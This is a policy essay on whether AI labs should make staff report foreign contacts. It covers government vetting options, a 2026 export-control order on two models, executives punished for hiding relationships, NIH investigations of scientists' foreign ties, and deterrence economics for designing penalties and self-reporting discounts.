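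Gekker and colleagues describe two ways the government could vet AI researchers in sensitive roles. It could extend formal clearances to them, or it could carry out selected parts of a clearance investigation, such as checks for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. Formal clearances would create a record that follows a person from job to job. Selected checks would do so only if the government kept its findings and gave them to the next employer.

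Khawam and Schnabel favour having the government keep sensitive intelligence to itself and send the company a recommendation about access. That would deal with Lyons's objection to showing candidates a counterintelligence assessment. They also suggest that Congress override the relevant state procedures for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs.

A programme based on a statute or executive order could also help a company defend itself in court, because federal discrimination law has an exception for jobs whose holders must meet a national-security requirement under such a programme. A company's private vetting scheme doesn't qualify, and it is uncertain whether voluntary help under the memorandum would qualify.

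Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, go further and argue that lab security should be a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. There is a good economic argument for this. A lab that vets strictly benefits the whole country by protecting its model weights, but it may lose recruits to a less careful competitor. If the government vetted people in the same roles at every lab, the strict lab would no longer be at a disadvantage.

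### The case against it

The strongest objection to requiring a full clearance for work on advanced models is that it would exclude many of the people who build them. The government normally grants clearances only to US citizens, and roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to a Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimate that Just Security cites. Some of the excluded researchers would take their skills to foreign competitors.

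Gekker and colleagues support enhanced checks but accept that overly restrictive ones can slow research and put off talented people. The experts they consulted ranked enhanced checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and left them out of their ten most important priorities. Only 14 people took part in the scoring workshop, so the ranking is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that specialists see vetting as the most urgent gap.

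Employees would also be giving the government a good deal of power over their careers. A company can already withdraw an employee's access unfairly, but she can look for work at a competitor. If every lab followed the same secret recommendation, one analyst's mistake could end her career in the field, and she might never learn what the mistake was. Courts would be unlikely to help much if they treated the recommendation like a clearance decision. The risk is greatest for someone who has criticised the government or refused to work on military projects.

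Letting an independent reviewer see the secret evidence would reduce this danger, as would having recommendations expire unless investigators renew them. Neither measure would help the government investigate more people, and its commitment to the problem is uncertain. IANS, citing The New York Times, reports that the government has disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. A new task force, announced in November 2026, is meant to guard against misuse of advanced AI by foreign states and criminals.

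### When the state controlled access directly

The government can also cut off access without vetting anyone. On 12 June 2026, one week after the memorandum, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to release two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even inside the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for all customers, and its foreign staff lost access too.

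The order relied on export-control law. Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person in San Francisco counts as exporting it to that person's country of nationality. An employer that needs a licence must apply for each employee separately and keep the employee away from the controlled work until the government answers. Licence exceptions cover some technology for nationals of partner countries, but Khawam and Schnabel note that Chinese nationals have no comparable exception.

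Third Way, a think tank, criticised the order as ad hoc. Officials had not systematically compared the risks of Fable 5 with those of other models. They acted after another company found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and alerted the administration. The order was not based on any employee's conduct, so foreign researchers lost access whether or not they had reported their contacts on time.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after about two weeks of negotiation, but only for those two models. It could issue a similar order for another model or lab. Khawam and Schnabel want the government to publish a framework for deciding most cases on an individual's contacts and conduct. A researcher who reported her contacts would then at least have a chance of keeping her access.

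## How companies have punished undisclosed relationships and interests

It is hard to find public cases in which an AI company punished someone only for failing to report a foreign contact. Companies have more often punished people who hid a workplace romance or a financial interest, and research institutions have punished scientists who hid foreign funding. The best-documented cases involve chief executives, because listed companies must announce their departure.

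### Four chief executives

Between 2019 and 2025, four large companies parted with chief executives who had hidden relationships.

| Executive | What he hid, and the rule | How it came out | What he lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Easterbrook, McDonald's | Sexual relationships with three employees, besides a relationship he had admitted. McDonald's banned relationships between managers and staff below them | An employee's tip in July 2020, eight months after he had left | Cash and shares worth more than $105 million |
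| Bernard Looney, BP | Past relationships with colleagues. BP's code required staff to disclose relationships that could cause a conflict of interest | Anonymous allegations in 2022, then new ones in 2023 | His job and up to £32.4 million in pay and shares |
| Ashley Buchanan, Kohl's | A relationship with the founder of a supplier. The company's code of ethics required him to disclose it | An outside law firm's investigation for the board's audit committee | His job, all his Kohl's share awards and part of a $2.5 million signing bonus |
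| Laurent Freixe, Nestlé | A romance with a direct subordinate, in breach of the company's code of conduct | Complaints to an internal hotline | His job, with no exit payment |

Easterbrook lost far more for lying than for the relationship that McDonald's first discovered. In autumn 2019 the company learned that he had been exchanging intimate messages and videos with an employee. He admitted this but told the company's lawyers that there had been no other relationships. The board dismissed him without cause, which let him keep share awards and collect severance. The package was worth about $40 million by outside estimates.

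After the tip the following summer, investigators searched the company's servers and found sexual photographs of other employees attached to e-mails he had sent from his work account to his private one. McDonald's sued, arguing that it would never have agreed to such generous terms if he had told the truth. He settled in December 2021. The Securities and Exchange Commission later fined him $400,000 for misleading investors about his departure and barred him for five years from running a public company. He neither admitted nor denied its findings.

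When the first allegations against Looney reached BP in 2022, he told the board about a small number of past relationships. The board found no breach of the code and kept him on, but asked him to confirm he had told it everything. In September 2023, after new allegations, he resigned and accepted that he had not been "fully transparent". Three months later the board concluded that he had knowingly misled it. It treated this as serious misconduct and dismissed him without notice. Looney said he was disappointed with how BP had handled the matter. In 2024 he became chair of Prometheus Hyperscale, an American developer of data centres.

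BP then changed its rule, which had required employees to judge for themselves whether a relationship could cause a conflict of interest. In 2024 the company told staff to disclose any intimate relationship with a colleague, and gave about 4,500 senior managers three months to report any from the previous three years. The same change would improve a contact-reporting rule, because an employee who has fallen for someone is badly placed to judge whether the relationship is a risk.

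Nestlé's first internal inquiry did not substantiate the complaints about Freixe, who had worked there for almost 40 years and had reportedly denied the relationship. After the hotline received more complaints, the board brought in outside lawyers, who found that the relationship existed. A security team that clears an employee after one interview could easily make the same mistake, especially if it has only the employee's word.

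Buchanan's case is the closest of the four to what a contact-reporting rule is meant to prevent, because the hidden relationship affected how he used his position. Kohl's found that he had told the company to do business with the woman's firm on "highly unusual terms" that favoured it. He had also arranged a multimillion-dollar consulting deal involving her. The board dismissed him for cause less than four months after he started. If he had disclosed the relationship in his first week, somebody else could have negotiated with her firm.

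As far as the companies have said, no executive in these cases came forward before someone else raised the matter. This is weak evidence that executives never do, because a chief executive who tells the board about a relationship and moves a colleague to another department doesn't usually make the news.

### Jensen Huang and Nvidia

The Nvidia case is closer in subject because it involves suspected spying for a foreign government. Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia and ran it for 33 years. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* (2026) reports that he had an affair with Alice Huang, an unrelated Chinese businesswoman who ran Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought Nvidia's chips. It also reports that US intelligence agencies suspect she was spying for China, which China has denied.

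Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he had not believed she was a spy and that the government had never warned him about her. *Jensen Huang testimony* (Bomey and Curi, 2026) reports that he said the affair began in late 2024 and ended in early 2026. Nvidia had put her company, Megaspeed, on its do-not-sell list in June 2025, so by his account the affair continued for months afterward. When senators pressed him on claims that Megaspeed had smuggled chips into China, he said he didn't believe it had, but that Nvidia wanted to find out.

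He has also said he doesn't believe he gave her any sensitive information. But *Jensen Huang Reportedly Had a Q-Level Nuclear Security Clearance* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that lawmakers who questioned him in private two days earlier said he had told them she once had unmonitored access to his computer. After the affair ended, she asked about a job at Nvidia. Huang testified that she "had some good ideas" but that his team decided not to hire her.

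Nvidia announced his resignation on 12 November without giving a reason. The board had been preparing to remove him, and President Trump had said that the FBI was investigating the romantic and business ties between the two. Reports had also emerged of relationships with subordinates, and Huang has acknowledged an affair with an Nvidia employee, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Jensen Huang Had Access to US Nuclear Secrets Amid 'Spygate' Probe* (2026). It is therefore hard to tell whether the pressure on him came more from the suspected spying or from his conduct towards staff.

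The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang forfeits US$108 million in unvested Nvidia equity* (2026) reports that Huang forfeited about $108 million in unvested equity when he left. This was slightly more than Easterbrook gave back, but only about 0.08% of Huang's wealth. The hypothetical engineer in the earlier example would lose more than 60% of the equity her company had granted her.

The resignation cost Nvidia's shareholders far more. The shares fell by as much as 14% that day and closed 4.3% lower. Huang's stake of about 3.5% lost more than $6 billion, which implies that the whole company lost roughly $170 billion in value. Few boards would find it easy to enforce a conduct rule when doing so costs shareholders that much.

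Eleven days later, Nvidia announced that the board had voted unanimously to reinstate him. Only days before, the chair had said that the board "does not intend" to bring him back, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026). In its announcement, the board said that it was now satisfied with his candour, that senior US officials had given it input, and that it was confident his return posed no national security risk. It didn't mention whether he would get the forfeited equity back.

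Accounts differ on how much the government influenced the board. Bomey and Curi write that the board acted under pressure from Trump, investors and employees, but Huang denies that Trump pressured it. The Pioneer's *Nvidia board unanimously reinstates Huang as CEO* (2026) reports that Trump had publicly called for Huang's return and said the attorney general had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct. According to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), Huang testified that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board.

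### What Nvidia's board was told

At the Senate hearing, Republican senator Pete Ricketts asked Huang whether he had ever misled the board about his romantic relationships. Huang answered that the board had not asked him directly until recently and that he had not volunteered the information (Wilson, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Senate hearing puts executive conduct risk in spotlight*). Ricketts proposed calling the directors to testify about what Huang had told them.

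If Huang's account is right, he differs from Easterbrook and Looney, who gave false or incomplete answers when their companies asked. A regular written question like the one in the model clause would have forced him to reveal the affair, refuse to answer or lie. The board might also have learned about Alice Huang while Nvidia was still selling chips to her company.

Huang also had a federal security clearance, so his case bears on how well the government's own penalties work. In 2019 the Energy Department gave him a Q clearance, which allows access to nuclear secrets, according to a CNN report cited by Harrison Dupré. Holders normally have to renew it every five years. He testified that he did not report Alice Huang because his lawyers had advised him he didn't have to disclose her "in the form", according to a New York Times article quoted in Slashdot's *Huang Says He Had Security Clearance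 But Did Not Report His Affair* (2026). It is unclear whether the lawyers knew about the affair.

Under SEAD 3, a clearance holder must report a continuing romance with a foreign national when it develops. Huang told a House committee that he knew almost nothing about his clearance or its reporting rules, according to the committee's Republican chair, Brian Mast. If that is true, the threat of losing the clearance could hardly have influenced him.

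News organisations disagree about when Huang lost his security clearance. CNN reported that he still held it in March 2026 and that the government revoked it only recently. But on 25 November, CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang still has security clearance, sources say* (2026) reported that he still had one. On either account, losing the clearance didn't stop him from running Nvidia, whereas a cleared engineer at a defence contractor would probably have lost her livelihood.

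Critics have focused on the message that Huang's return as Nvidia's CEO sends to staff. The company's code of conduct warns against personal relationships, and experts interviewed by HR Brew argued that the board broke the code by bringing him back. One asked what human resources could now tell an employee who reported an affair. Amy Diehl, who researches gender equity, said that leaders should follow the same rules as their employees. A governance expert quoted in CBS News' *Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said* (2026) called the directors' decision a "lack of courage".

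The board defends its decision by saying that Huang is the right person to lead the company and that it consulted the government first. Its penalty may not be final, because a committee of independent directors with its own lawyers is still investigating. Huang has promised to cooperate. But by reinstating him before the committee had finished, the board made it harder for the committee to recommend removing him again.

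Nvidia has also announced a new board committee to oversee national security risks and export controls, and it is looking for a chief compliance officer who will report to a committee of the board. Under a contact-reporting rule, a director or an officer who answers to the board would be a better person to receive the chief executive's reports than a security team that works for him. That team is poorly placed to investigate him, and he may not want to tell his subordinates about an affair.

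### Thinking Machines and OpenAI

On 14 January 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced that Thinking Machines Lab, the AI start-up she founded, had parted ways with Barret Zoph, its technology chief and one of its co-founders. About an hour later, OpenAI announced that it was rehiring Zoph, who had worked there until 2024. Two of his colleagues at the start-up returned to OpenAI with him.

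The people involved disagree about why Zoph left. The Wall Street Journal reported that Murati had confronted him the previous summer about a relationship with a colleague. Someone close to the start-up told WIRED that Zoph had shared confidential information with competitors, but WIRED could not verify this.

Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, gave staff a different account. She said that Zoph told Murati on the Monday that he was thinking of leaving, that Murati dismissed him on the Wednesday, and that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns about him. Zoph said that Thinking Machines dismissed him only after learning he had decided to leave, and that it had not accused him of unethical conduct.

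If Thinking Machines dismissed its co-founder because of the relationship, it waited about six months to act. If it dismissed him because he was leaving, the case has nothing to do with undisclosed relationships. An outsider can't tell which is true, partly because Thinking Machines had just lost him to OpenAI, and each company had an interest in its own version.

The case suggests that a penalty at one company may not stop another from hiring the person. OpenAI hired Zoph even though it knew Murati had concerns about him. That may have been the right decision if the concerns were unfounded. But a lab recruiting someone has a reason to discount what their last employer says, and the last employer has a reason to exaggerate. Any shared record of serious breaches would have to overcome both incentives.

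In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information in connection with prediction markets, where people bet on future events such as product launches. OpenAI said its policies forbid employees from using such information for personal gain. It did not name the employee or say how much money was involved.

That dismissal is one of the few public examples involving an ordinary employee at an AI lab. But the employee broke a ban on using information, not a duty to report, and telling the company about the bets wouldn't have made them acceptable. The bets may also have been easier to trace than a private friendship, which leaves no public record. Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, records trades on a public blockchain, so anyone can look for new accounts that place large and unusually well-timed bets.

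### Scientists who hid foreign ties

The closest precedent for punishing people who fail to report foreign contacts comes from American medical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funds much of this research, requires institutions to disclose the other support their scientists receive, including money from abroad. In August 2018, its director wrote to about 10,000 institutions to warn that some scientists were hiding foreign ties. NIH then began writing to individual institutions about named employees.

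MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston received letters about five scientists. In 2019, it began dismissal proceedings against three of them. Two resigned before they could be dismissed, and the third contested the decision. The centre decided that the fourth case did not justify dismissal, and it was still investigating the fifth when the story became public. Earlier, in 2017, the centre had given the FBI access to the network accounts of 23 employees.

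The numbers grew quickly as other institutions investigated their own staff. The two sets of figures below come from NIH officials, as reported by the journal *Science*.

| | By June 2020 | By early 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists investigated | 189 | 246 |
| Scientists who lost their jobs, including by resigning | 54 | 103 |
| Share who lost their jobs | 29% | 42% |

In the 2020 figures, about 70% of the scientists had not told NIH about a foreign grant, and 54% had not disclosed that they belonged to a foreign talent programme, which typically pays a scientist to do research or build a laboratory abroad. Grants and programme memberships both leave paperwork, and some scientists had even listed their Chinese employers or grants on published papers. By 2023, institutions had failed to find evidence to support NIH's suspicions in only 14 of the 246 cases.

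That is a high rate of confirmation, but the institutions often confirmed a failure to disclose rather than theft or spying. Many scientists said the rules had been unclear and their own universities had encouraged them to work with China. Emory University dismissed the geneticist Li Xiao-Jiang in 2019, saying he had not fully disclosed his Chinese funding and research. He replied that he had told Emory about his work in China every year since 2012. He later pleaded guilty to filing a false tax return that left out foreign income.

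Institutions also reacted very differently to similar letters. Baylor College of Medicine, in the same Houston medical district as MD Anderson, corrected its scientists' disclosures and dismissed nobody. The lapses at Baylor may have been less serious, but a scientist's career still seems to have depended partly on which institution employed them.

By 2023, about 81% of the scientists under investigation were Asian, and 91% of the cases concerned ties to China. These figures don't establish whether investigators looked equally hard for undisclosed grants from Germany or Japan, although supporters of the investigations can answer that China ran the talent programmes that worried the government most. The same pattern at an AI company would invite discrimination claims.

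Some of the scientists took their expertise to China. Xifeng Wu, a cancer epidemiologist and US citizen, resigned from MD Anderson in January 2019 after an investigation into her ties to China. Nobody charged her with a crime, and she became dean of the school of public health at Zhejiang University. Li continued his research at Jinan University in Guangzhou. An AI company that dismisses a researcher over a harmless friendship may likewise lead that person to take their knowledge to the country the company was worried about.

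These institutions, however, were acting partly under pressure from NIH, which could remove a scientist from a grant or demand money back. An institution that did nothing might put its own funding at risk. A private AI company usually faces no such pressure.

### How far these cases apply to AI staff

The executives' cases are a poor guide to how much money an ordinary engineer would lose. Chief executives negotiate their contracts individually, and boards often reserve wide powers to cancel or recover the chief executive's pay. BP could take back part of a bonus it had already paid Looney, which few engineers' contracts would allow.

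Publicity was also a large part of the executives' punishment. Looney's and Freixe's departures made headlines around the world, and Huang had to answer questions about his affair on television. An engineer's dismissal normally stays private, as the OpenAI trader's did, which is fairer to someone who may have made a small mistake.

A workplace romance is much easier to discover than a foreign contact. Both people work for the company, colleagues may see them together, and either of them may eventually complain. At McDonald's, the evidence was on the company's own servers. When an intelligence officer befriends an engineer, only the engineer works for the company, and the officer has probably been trained to avoid attention. They can arrange everything on the engineer's personal phone, and the officer won't report the relationship to the company when it ends.

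Even Nvidia, which had much to lose, doesn't appear to have found the affair through its own controls. The board said it opened its investigation in light of recent press reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. Few reporters investigate whom a mid-level engineer meets. Companies therefore probably uncover a smaller share of foreign contacts than of office romances, although nobody has measured either.

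The rules also have different purposes. Companies restrict relationships between managers and subordinates because of the risk of pressure and favouritism, so a relationship can be a breach even if both people disclose it. A contact-reporting rule allows the engineer's friendship and penalizes only her failure to report it. Boards that dismiss executives for sleeping with subordinates may be reacting mainly to the abuse of power, and might forgive a junior employee who failed to mention a foreign boyfriend.

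The scientists are a better guide than the executives on that point. Most of them could have lawfully accepted foreign money if they had disclosed it, and most were not famous or especially rich, but dozens still lost their jobs. This suggests that employers will punish non-reporting severely when a funder insists, even without evidence of theft. It is less clear that an AI company would do so on its own initiative, particularly if the employee were as hard to replace as Zoph or Huang.

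## Whether the threat of dismissal makes employees report

If the company first hears about the engineer's dinners with the investor from a colleague in September, it has missed the chance to learn in June what he wanted. The threat of dismissal is most useful if it makes her report him in June. Whether it does depends on how she weighs the possible consequences of reporting against those of staying silent and being found out.

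### Comparing the two risks

Let r be an employee's expected loss from reporting a contact, p the probability that the employer learns of the contact some other way, and D the loss from dismissal. If the company dismisses everyone it catches, the expected loss from staying silent is p × D. An employee who considers only expected losses reports when r is less than p × D.

The following figures are invented. The engineer thinks there is a 5% chance that she would lose access to the model weights if she reported. She values that access, with the projects and promotions that depend on it, at $1 million, so r is $50,000. Dismissal would cost her $2.7 million in unvested equity, as in the earlier example, but she expects a new job to make up about $600,000 of it, so D is $2.1 million. She puts p at 2%. The expected cost of staying silent is therefore $42,000, which is less than the $50,000 expected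 cost of reporting, so she does not report.

| What changes | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50,000 | $42,000 | Stays silent |
| D rises by half, to $3.15 million | $50,000 | $63,000 | Reports |
| p rises by half, to 3% | $50,000 | $63,000 | Reports |
| r falls by half | $25,000 | $42,000 | Reports |
| A rival replaces most of her equity, so D is $670,000 | $50,000 | $13,400 | Stays silent |
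| A rival does so and r falls by half | $25,000 | $13,400 | Stays silent |

The starting figures are close to the point where she would report, and raising the detection probability, p, to 2.4% would be enough. But the company has little power to raise D, her loss from dismissal. In the earlier example, a finding of cause added $210,000 to that loss, which would raise the cost of silence only to $46,200. The company could grant her more unvested equity, but a competitor can undo the effect by hiring her, as OpenAI did with Barret Zoph. If she expects such an offer, p would have to be about 7.5% before silence became the worse choice.

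She may also doubt that the company would dismiss her. It would have to learn of the contact, prove that she knew enough to report it, and then decide to dismiss her. If she thinks it would dismiss only half of the people it catches, her expected loss from staying silent is $21,000. A researcher who thinks she is irreplaceable will estimate an even smaller loss.

An employee who looks several years ahead, however, has more reason to report than one who thinks only about this year. If the chance of detection is 2% a year and she plans to stay for four years, the company has almost an 8% chance of catching her in that time. With D unchanged, silence would then cost her about $163,000. In practice D falls as her shares vest, unless she receives new grants, but silence would still cost her more than it would over a single year.

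Caution also matters, because most people dislike a small chance of a very large loss more than its average cost would suggest. Suppose her total wealth, including unvested shares, is $4 million, and that losing a given percentage of it hurts her equally however wealthy she is, a common assumption in economics. The risk in reporting is then as bad for her as a certain loss of about $57,000, compared with about $59,000 for the risk in silence, so she would narrowly prefer to report.

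The effect of the threat is harder to predict for an employee on a work visa. If having to leave the country adds $1 million to D, silence costs $62,000 and she should report. But if she also believes the company is more suspicious of foreign staff, and sees a 10% chance of losing access by reporting, reporting costs $100,000 and she stays silent.

### After the deadline

Under the model clause, the engineer had until Monday 8 June to report the investor. Suppose she forgets, remembers on Tuesday, and knows that the company dismisses everyone who reports late. Reporting now costs her r + D, or arguably only D, since someone without a job has no access left to lose. Even D alone is more than p × D unless she is certain that the company will catch her. The expected cost of staying silent is still $42,000, compared with at least $2.1 million for reporting.

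A harsher penalty doesn't give employees who have missed the deadline a financial reason to come forward, because it raises the cost of both silence and honesty. If the company doubles the penalty, the expected cost of staying silent is $84,000, while the cost of coming forward is at least $4.2 million.

Even a small chance of dismissal can have this effect. In the version of the example where r is $25,000, the engineer would have reported on time. But if a late report carries even a 1% chance of dismissal, coming forward late costs her an expected $46,000, so she is better off staying silent. The model clause's promise that a late report "will count in your favour" is better than nothing, but she could easily read it as leaving much more than a 1% chance of dismissal.

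The problem affects even careful employees. Friendships often become reportable gradually, so an employee may not realize she should have reported someone until the deadline has passed. Under a strict rule, the threat of dismissal gives her a strong reason to report before the deadline but an equally strong reason to keep quiet after it.

### How large the discount should be

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) is the standard economic analysis of this problem. In its basic model, an authority checks people with probability p and fines violators it catches s. Violators who report themselves first pay a smaller fine, r, and aren't checked. They therefore report only if r is no more than the expected fine for staying silent, p × s.

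Suppose the authority sets r equal to p × s. The average penalty for breaking the rule is then the same as before, so no more people break it. Those who do break it now report themselves, which saves the authority the cost of checking them. They also face a small certain penalty instead of a chance of a large one, which is an advantage if they dislike risk.

The necessary discount is s × (1 − p), where s is the loss from dismissal and p is the probability of detection, so it must be larger when detection is less likely. At a detection probability of 2%, the discount has to be 98%. If dismissal costs the engineer $2.1 million, her total loss from reporting late, including embarrassment and any lost access, must be no more than $42,000, or about five and a half weeks of her $400,000 salary. A company might consider a final written warning and a year away from the model weights generous, yet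 that penalty could still be too harsh to make late reporting worthwhile for her.

The discount for reporting can shrink as evidence builds up. Kaplow and Shavell argue that the reduction for confessing should be large when the police know almost nothing and small when they already have a strong case. If the engineer knows that a colleague saw her at dinner, and thinks there is a 40% chance that he will mention it, silence has an expected cost of $840,000. She might then come forward even if she expected to lose a project and a bonus for doing so. Clearance adjudicators do much the same when they give credit for prompt corrections.

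Kaplow and Shavell's model needs some adjustment for contact reporting. In it, people report harmful acts that the authority wants to discourage, so even those who own up should face some penalty. A company generally doesn't want to stop its engineers making friends, so it has no reason to penalize a report that arrives on time. It needs to penalize only lateness, to give people a reason to meet the deadline. Early reports also have a larger benefit than saving on investigations, which is that they can limit harm. Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote that early news of a toxic spill may help to limit the damage, and for a company facing a foreign intelligence service, this is the main purpose of the rule.

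In the model, everyone who breaks the rule reports it if penalties are set optimally. Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why some people don't in practice. The discount for reporting may be too small. People may underestimate the penalty or the chance of detection, or may not realise that the rule covers what they did, as when a firm doesn't know that a chemical it uses is regulated. Some people also know they are unusually hard to catch.

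That last group is a serious problem for an AI company. An engineer who sees the investor only on trips abroad, and messages him only from her own phone, might think she has a 0.2% chance of being detected. Her expected loss from staying silent is then $4,200, which almost any awkwardness about reporting would outweigh. A discount that suits the average employee will be too small for the employee who hides a contact most carefully.

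Kaplow and Shavell observe that penalty discounts for self-reporting are often modest in practice, even where detection is far from certain. They also extend their argument to private employers, such as those that punish staff who admit to drug use or petty theft less severely than staff they catch.

In their model, the penalty for silence should also be as large as possible, up to everything the person owns, because the authority can then check fewer people. In theory, a 1% chance of losing $4.2 million deters silence as well as a 2% chance of losing $2.1 million. Research on how people respond to penalties gives little support to that part of the theory.

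### Certainty and severity of punishment

Decades of research in criminology suggests that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises a 2013 essay by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, says that even draconian punishment is an ineffective deterrent if criminals think the police are unlikely to catch them. It calls the certainty of being caught a "vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Nagin's separate review for economists, *Deterrence* (2013), found that studies consistently show a deterrent effect from increased police presence, but at most a modest one from lengthening already long prison sentences. Tyler (2024) ranks the likelihood of punishment as the most important factor in deterrence, followed by its speed and then its severity, but adds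 that people's estimates of risk don't always affect whether they break rules.

In the engineer's arithmetic, raising p by half had the same effect as raising D by half. People respond to the two differently, perhaps partly because many treat a 2% chance of being caught as no chance, and a bigger penalty makes no difference to someone who has ruled that out. Detection also has consequences that the employer doesn't set, such as a spouse's anger or colleagues' contempt. A higher chance of detection makes those consequences more likely, but a harsher penalty doesn't change them.

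The findings on long prison sentences are about making an already severe penalty more severe, so they give reason to doubt that a company would get many more reports by threatening employees' vested shares as well as their jobs. They don't show that a company could do without a penalty. An engineer with a mortgage and millions in unvested equity may also respond more strongly to a threat than the typical person in a study of crime.

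Experiments with paid workers are more relevant to employers. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), by Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor, reports a field experiment at a telephone fundraising company. Employees earned more if they claimed more successful calls, so they had a reason to invent some. The company checked by calling donors back, and the researchers varied how much checking the employees experienced.

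A significant share of the employees behaved like rational cheaters and made more false claims when checking appeared to fall off. But a substantial proportion didn't respond to the change. Employees' responses were related to how well they felt the employer treated them in general. The experiment is valuable because it measured what people did on the job. But the employer could easily check for this kind of cheating, whereas an AI company can't call an intelligence officer to confirm contact with one of its engineers.

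In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins and checked some of their work. Checking improved the quality of the work only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh, which suggests that severity can matter when detection is a real possibility. But the students whose work they checked were also less punctual, whatever the penalty. About 10% of all participants stole, and checking made no difference to that rate. Short jobs for students differ greatly from careers in AI, but the result is a reason not to assume that strictly checking one kind of behaviour will make people more honest in general.

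### Surveys about security rules

In the research closest to contact reporting, employees answer questions about their company's information-security rules. *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) combined 35 such studies, with 10,547 observations in total. It calculated how strongly employees' compliance correlated with how severe and how certain they thought the penalties were, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

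| Studies included | Correlation with severity | Correlation with certainty |
|---|---|---|
| All studies of formal penalties | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Behaviour without malice | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Partly or wholly malicious behaviour | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Following a rule | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Breaking a rule | 0.32 | 0.27 |

The rows below the first also include informal penalties, such as losing a manager's respect.

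These are small to medium effects. In the first row, severity accounts for about 8% of the differences between people and certainty for about 11%. That gap is smaller than the margin of error, so the surveys show nothing like the dominance of certainty that Nagin's essay describes. Speed of punishment had the weakest correlation, 0.22, although only four studies measured it. Results also vary widely between studies, with correlations for the severity of formal penalties ranging from slightly below zero to 0.54.

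Reporting a contact is something a rule requires, so the studies of rule-following are probably the closest match. Certainty was more strongly correlated with behaviour in those studies than in studies of rule-breaking, the opposite of what Trang and Brendel had expected. They suggest a possible explanation from the psychology of gains and losses but say it needs more research. If the pattern is real, a company would do better to make employees expect to be asked about their contacts than to make the penalty more frightening.

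The severity and certainty of penalties also correlated less strongly with behaviour in countries such as the United States, where people are less inclined to accept unequal authority. The correlations there were 0.26 for severity and 0.29 for certainty, against 0.37 and 0.56 in countries such as China and South Korea. These national averages are a poor basis for predicting how an individual employee from either place will behave.

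*Seeing the forest and the trees* (Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, 2017) sorted 105 possible influences on compliance from 25 studies into 17 categories. It found that employees' attitudes, norms and beliefs mattered, while rewards and punishments had a relatively weak link with compliance. That fits the call-centre result, in which many people's honesty didn't depend on how closely the company was watching.

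In many of these surveys, the same person answers questions about the penalties and about their own intentions, often in one sitting. A conscientious employee may both take the penalties seriously and intend to comply, without one causing the other. Trang and Brendel deliberately excluded effects from experiments that manipulated the penalties, so their figures can't establish the direction of cause and effect. They also warn that journals prefer to publish significant results, although they searched dissertations and conference papers to reduce that bias.

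They also found that studies using hypothetical scenarios gave much the same results as studies asking people about their own workplace. This agreement doesn't show that either kind of study matches behaviour, because the second kind also relied heavily on what people said they would do, with statements such as "I predict I will change my password within the next week".

Stated intentions are probably even less reliable for contacts than for passwords. An engineer can sincerely say that she would report a romance with a foreign national, then feel differently once she is in one and he has asked her to keep it private. The surveys are reasonable evidence that employees pay some attention to penalties, and that the chance of detection matters at least as much as the size of the penalty. A company can't use them to estimate how many extra reports a threat of dismissal would produce, and nobody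 seems to have tested that directly.

### Which employees the threat can move

Siponen, Soliman and Vance (2021) urge researchers to examine the assumptions behind deterrence theory before applying it to workplace security, because they may not hold in every setting. One relevant assumption is that people know they are choosing whether to follow a rule. An employee who has forgotten the rule, or never understood that it covered the man from the conference, isn't comparing r with p × D.

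A threat can help that employee only by making the rule easier to remember. Seeing the word "dismissal" beside a question in January may do that, but a reminder before a conference would probably work as well and frighten fewer people. The weaker correlation with severity of punishment in the studies of behaviour without malice is consistent with this.

Embarrassed employees do make the comparison, but much of what they fear is unrelated to their access to models. Suppose the engineer was having an affair with the investor and would give up $200,000 to keep it from her husband and colleagues. If she assumes that a report would expose the affair, r rises from $50,000 to $250,000. To get her to report, the company would need either a detection probability of about 12% or a D of $12.5 million.

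The company could achieve more by making exposure less likely. If a discreet security officer convinces her that her husband has only a 5% chance of finding out, the affair adds $10,000 to r instead of $200,000. That leaves r at $60,000, still above the $42,000 cost of silence, but a modest increase in the chance of detection, to 3%, would now be enough to make her report. The threat of dismissal is most likely to change the decision of someone like her, who has a real secret but hasn't done anything the company would want to punish.

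An employee who already works for a foreign government or a competitor could lose secret payments and go to prison if she reported the contact truthfully. If she would pay $5 million to avoid that, r is more than twice D, because dismissal would cost her only $2.1 million. She therefore wouldn't report even if she were certain that the company would catch her. She is also already working for them despite the risk of prison, which is much worse than losing her job.

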